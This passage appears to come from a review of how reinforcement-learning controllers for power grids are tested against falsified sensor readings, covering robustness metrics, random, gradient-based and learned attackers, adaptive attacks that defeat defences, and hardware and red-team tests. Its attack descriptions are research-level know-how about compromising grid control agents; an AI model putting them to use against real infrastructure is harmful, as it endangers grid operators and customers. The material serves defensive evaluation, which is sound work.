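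### Robustness and resilience metrics for congestion management

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be robust but gives no detailed method for measuring it. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) proposes a set of measures for RL agents that relieve overloaded transmission lines. In the paper, "robustness" means how well an agent keeps performing when its inputs are wrong, and "resilience" means how well it recovers afterwards.

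Their robustness measures compare the same agent with and without false readings:

- the total reward lost;
- the number of actions that change, and how similar the new actions are to the original ones;
- the number of steps before the grid fails;
- the reward per action, which falls if the agent makes unnecessary changes;
- how often altering a particular reading changes the action, which identifies the meters most worth protecting.

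Measures of resilience include the time from the start of the disturbance to the lowest reward, the time from there to the highest reward that follows, and the area between the disturbed and undisturbed reward curves. Another measure is how closely the grid's condition resembles what it would have been without the false readings.

The tests used an existing Grid2Op agent on the IEEE 14-bus system, in 35 episodes of up to four weeks each. Three programs falsified the agent's readings without changing the grid itself. The first imitated faulty meters by setting a random reading to zero or multiplying it by a random factor, typically for about half an hour. The second changed readings by up to 10% at every step, using gradients estimated from the agent's responses. The third used RL to learn when and how to attack.

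| Source of false readings | Reward kept | Actions changed per 1,000 steps | Steps for the grid's condition to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random faults | Mostly over 90% | 6.1–33.7 | 288–339 |
| Estimated gradients | Over 90% | 1.7 | 452 |
| Learned attacker | Under 30% | 53.4 | 1,057 |

The learned attacker changed only about 5% of the Grid2Op agent's actions but removed more than 70% of its reward. The agent would have seemed robust if it had been tested only with random faults and gradient-based attacks. An attack on Broda-Milian and colleagues' battery controller changed many actions but removed little reward, so counting changed actions can either understate or overstate the damage.

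The learned attacker could also replace up to three readings at once with zero or a very large number, while the gradient attack stayed within 10%. A basic plausibility check might catch such extreme values. Some of the gap between the two attacks may come from this extra freedom and not from better timing. Repeating the test with the learned attacker held to 10% throughout would show whether it does.

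The recovery figures also need careful interpretation. After the learned attacks, the grid's condition took an average of 1,057 five-minute steps, nearly four days, to reach its closest match to the undisturbed case, which may not be a full recovery. If the grid fails early under an agent, there is also little time to observe a recovery, and that agent's average covers only the part of the episode before the failure.

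Tjhay and colleagues tested only one agent and no defences, and they leave what score should count as safe to later work. The measures would be most useful for comparing the same agent before and after adding a defence.

### Attackers that adapt to the defence

Earlier work in deep RL gives good reason to distrust a defence tested only against the attack used to build it. *Adversarial Policies* (2019) trained an adversary to beat a fixed RL agent, then fine-tuned the agent against that adversary. When the attack was trained again, it beat the fine-tuned agent. Pan and colleagues cite this work and use the same kind of defence on the grid, so their 32% may not hold against a retrained attack.

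More recently, *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes attacks in the strategy game StarCraft II by agents that share the environment with the victim. Retraining the victim against three fixed attackers did not converge and significantly hurt its normal play. An existing countermeasure, PATROL, failed once the researchers retrained the attackers and changed their number.

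Not every defence fails in this way. *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (2022) tested a detector and a filter that cleans the readings. The adaptive attacker had to fool the policy, the filter and the detector all at once. In the worst case, a simulated four-legged robot earned 28% less reward under this attack than under the ordinary one. In some other tests it earned more, because fooling all three was too hard. Combining a monitor with a learned controller can therefore hinder even an attacker who knows about both.

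The filters for the self-driving car have not been tested against an adaptive attack. Mohan and colleagues' attack uses the gradient of the driving policy without accounting for the filters in front of it. An adaptive version would include the filters in the calculation.

Training one new attacker may not be enough, because the strength of a learned attack depends on settings such as its learning rate. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) trained 2,328 attackers for each controller, compared with 30 to 200 in typical earlier work. They found that the settings that produce the strongest attacker against one controller often work badly against another. A controller can therefore look robust only because nobody tuned the attack for it.

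The number of combinations of settings tried matters if those that produce a dangerous attacker are rare. Suppose one in 100 randomly chosen combinations does. Thirty tries would have a 26% chance of finding at least one, and 200 tries would have an 87% chance. With 2,328 tries, a miss is almost impossible.

Testing this thoroughly takes a lot of computing time. If training each attacker took an hour, 2,328 of them would occupy one machine for 97 days, and training with a detailed grid simulator could easily take longer. Energy researchers could start with a few dozen attackers of several types, retrain them for each defended controller, and report the worst result. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* does this with three kinds of learned attack and many more attackers.

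### What else a convincing test needs

A test should include at least one kind of attack that the controller never met in training. Chung and Zhang trained a controller against FGSM and also tested it against PGD. It recovered 86% of the loss under FGSM and 75% under PGD. But the two attacks are similar, since both use gradients to alter the same voltage readings. A replay of old readings or a slow drift in one meter would be a harder test.

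Several training runs are needed to separate a defence's effect from luck. Pan and colleagues trained three controllers of each kind and give a standard error of 4.9 for the defended score of −39.0. A change of one standard error in that score would move the recovery share from 32% to 28% or 36%. They also evaluated each controller three times and kept the lowest score, which suits a test of robustness. Chung and Zhang report one controller of each kind, so their 89% has no such range.

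The comparison should include a conventional controller because a defended RL controller can beat an undefended one and still be the wrong choice. In the New York battery study by Chen, Kuo and Ou, predictive control earned slightly more than RL both before and during the lockdown. A fair comparison would also include an attack designed for the conventional controller. Shereen and colleagues did this in their microgrid study, and the learned controllers held up better.

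Computing time should cover both training and each decision in operation. According to Andam and colleagues, training a second RL agent as the attacker roughly doubles the computing cost. Their own method, Advis, avoids this by reusing data from ordinary training. It calculates how false readings could shift the controller's actions, then gives each recorded run a weight according to how likely a misled controller would be to produce it:

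weight = product over all steps of (probability of the action when misled / probability when it was recorded).

If each action is half as likely when the controller is misled, a run of two steps has a weight of one quarter. Over 24 hourly steps, the weight shrinks to about six in 100 million, so the run adds almost nothing to the estimate. Andam and colleagues limit this problem by using short stretches of data and increasing the attack budget gradually. In tests on simulated robots, they report better worst-case results and more efficient training than earlier methods, but they did not test an energy system.

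Equipment wear and false alarms should be measured on days without an attack. Wear is best reported as moves per day for each type of device, and false alarms as the number per day when checks run as often as the operator would run them.

### Hardware and field tests

A hardware-in-the-loop test connects real equipment to a simulated grid that runs in real time. It can expose communication delays, noisy meters and devices that respond differently from their models, without putting customers at risk. Most of the available tests cover RL agents that defend the grid, and few cover defences for the agents themselves.

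The most detailed account is Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Supervisory Parameter Adjustment for Distribution Energy Storage* (2023). An RL agent adjusted healthy batteries after a simulated cyber attack switched off the others on one phase of the network, leaving the voltages unbalanced. The scenario came from Ocracoke Island in North Carolina. Rooftop solar panels and Tesla Powerwall batteries supplied live measurements to a simulation of a 37-bus feeder. In one experiment, the agent reduced the voltage imbalance by about one percentage point without making the batteries less effective at limiting peak demand.

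The hardware loop was incomplete because the batteries could not accept the agent's reactive power commands. The researchers simulated that part of the batteries' response, using real measurements as input.

The project also hired a red team from Siemens to defeat the agent. The team looked for damaging attacks using Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many sequences of moves and concentrates on the promising ones. The team found scenarios in which the agent was ineffective, including one in which the attacker kept changing the settings of the compromised devices. The report's main conclusion was that the agent performed worse on attacks outside its training set. Most of the energy studies lack this kind of independent test.

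Two studies from 2024 ran RL defenders on real-time hardware platforms. *Learning-Enabled Adaptive Voltage Protection Against Load Alteration Attacks On Smart Grids* (2024) trained an agent to adjust voltage protection thresholds against an adversary that falsified temperature readings from heating and cooling equipment. The researchers used the hardware to check that the agent could work in real time. *Smart Grid Security* (2024) tested an agent that decides when to activate protection on grids of 14, 37 and 39 buses. In its most severe case, an attacker used hijacked devices to manipulate 30% of the load, and the agent prevented damage to customers' equipment.

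These platforms show that an agent can respond quickly enough, but the grid is still a model. No one appears to have published a field trial of a defended RL controller under attack on a working energy system. Two studies come closest. The Darmstadt factory trial used real equipment but did not include an attack. Haider and colleagues tested their sensor-shuffling defence against attacks, but on a real-time simulator with only one physical sensor.

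An operator could narrow this gap without risking supply by running a defended controller alongside the existing one. The defended controller would receive live readings, some deliberately falsified, and the operator would record its actions without carrying them out. A few months of this would show how often the controller raises false alarms and how much switching it requests, but not how the grid would have responded.
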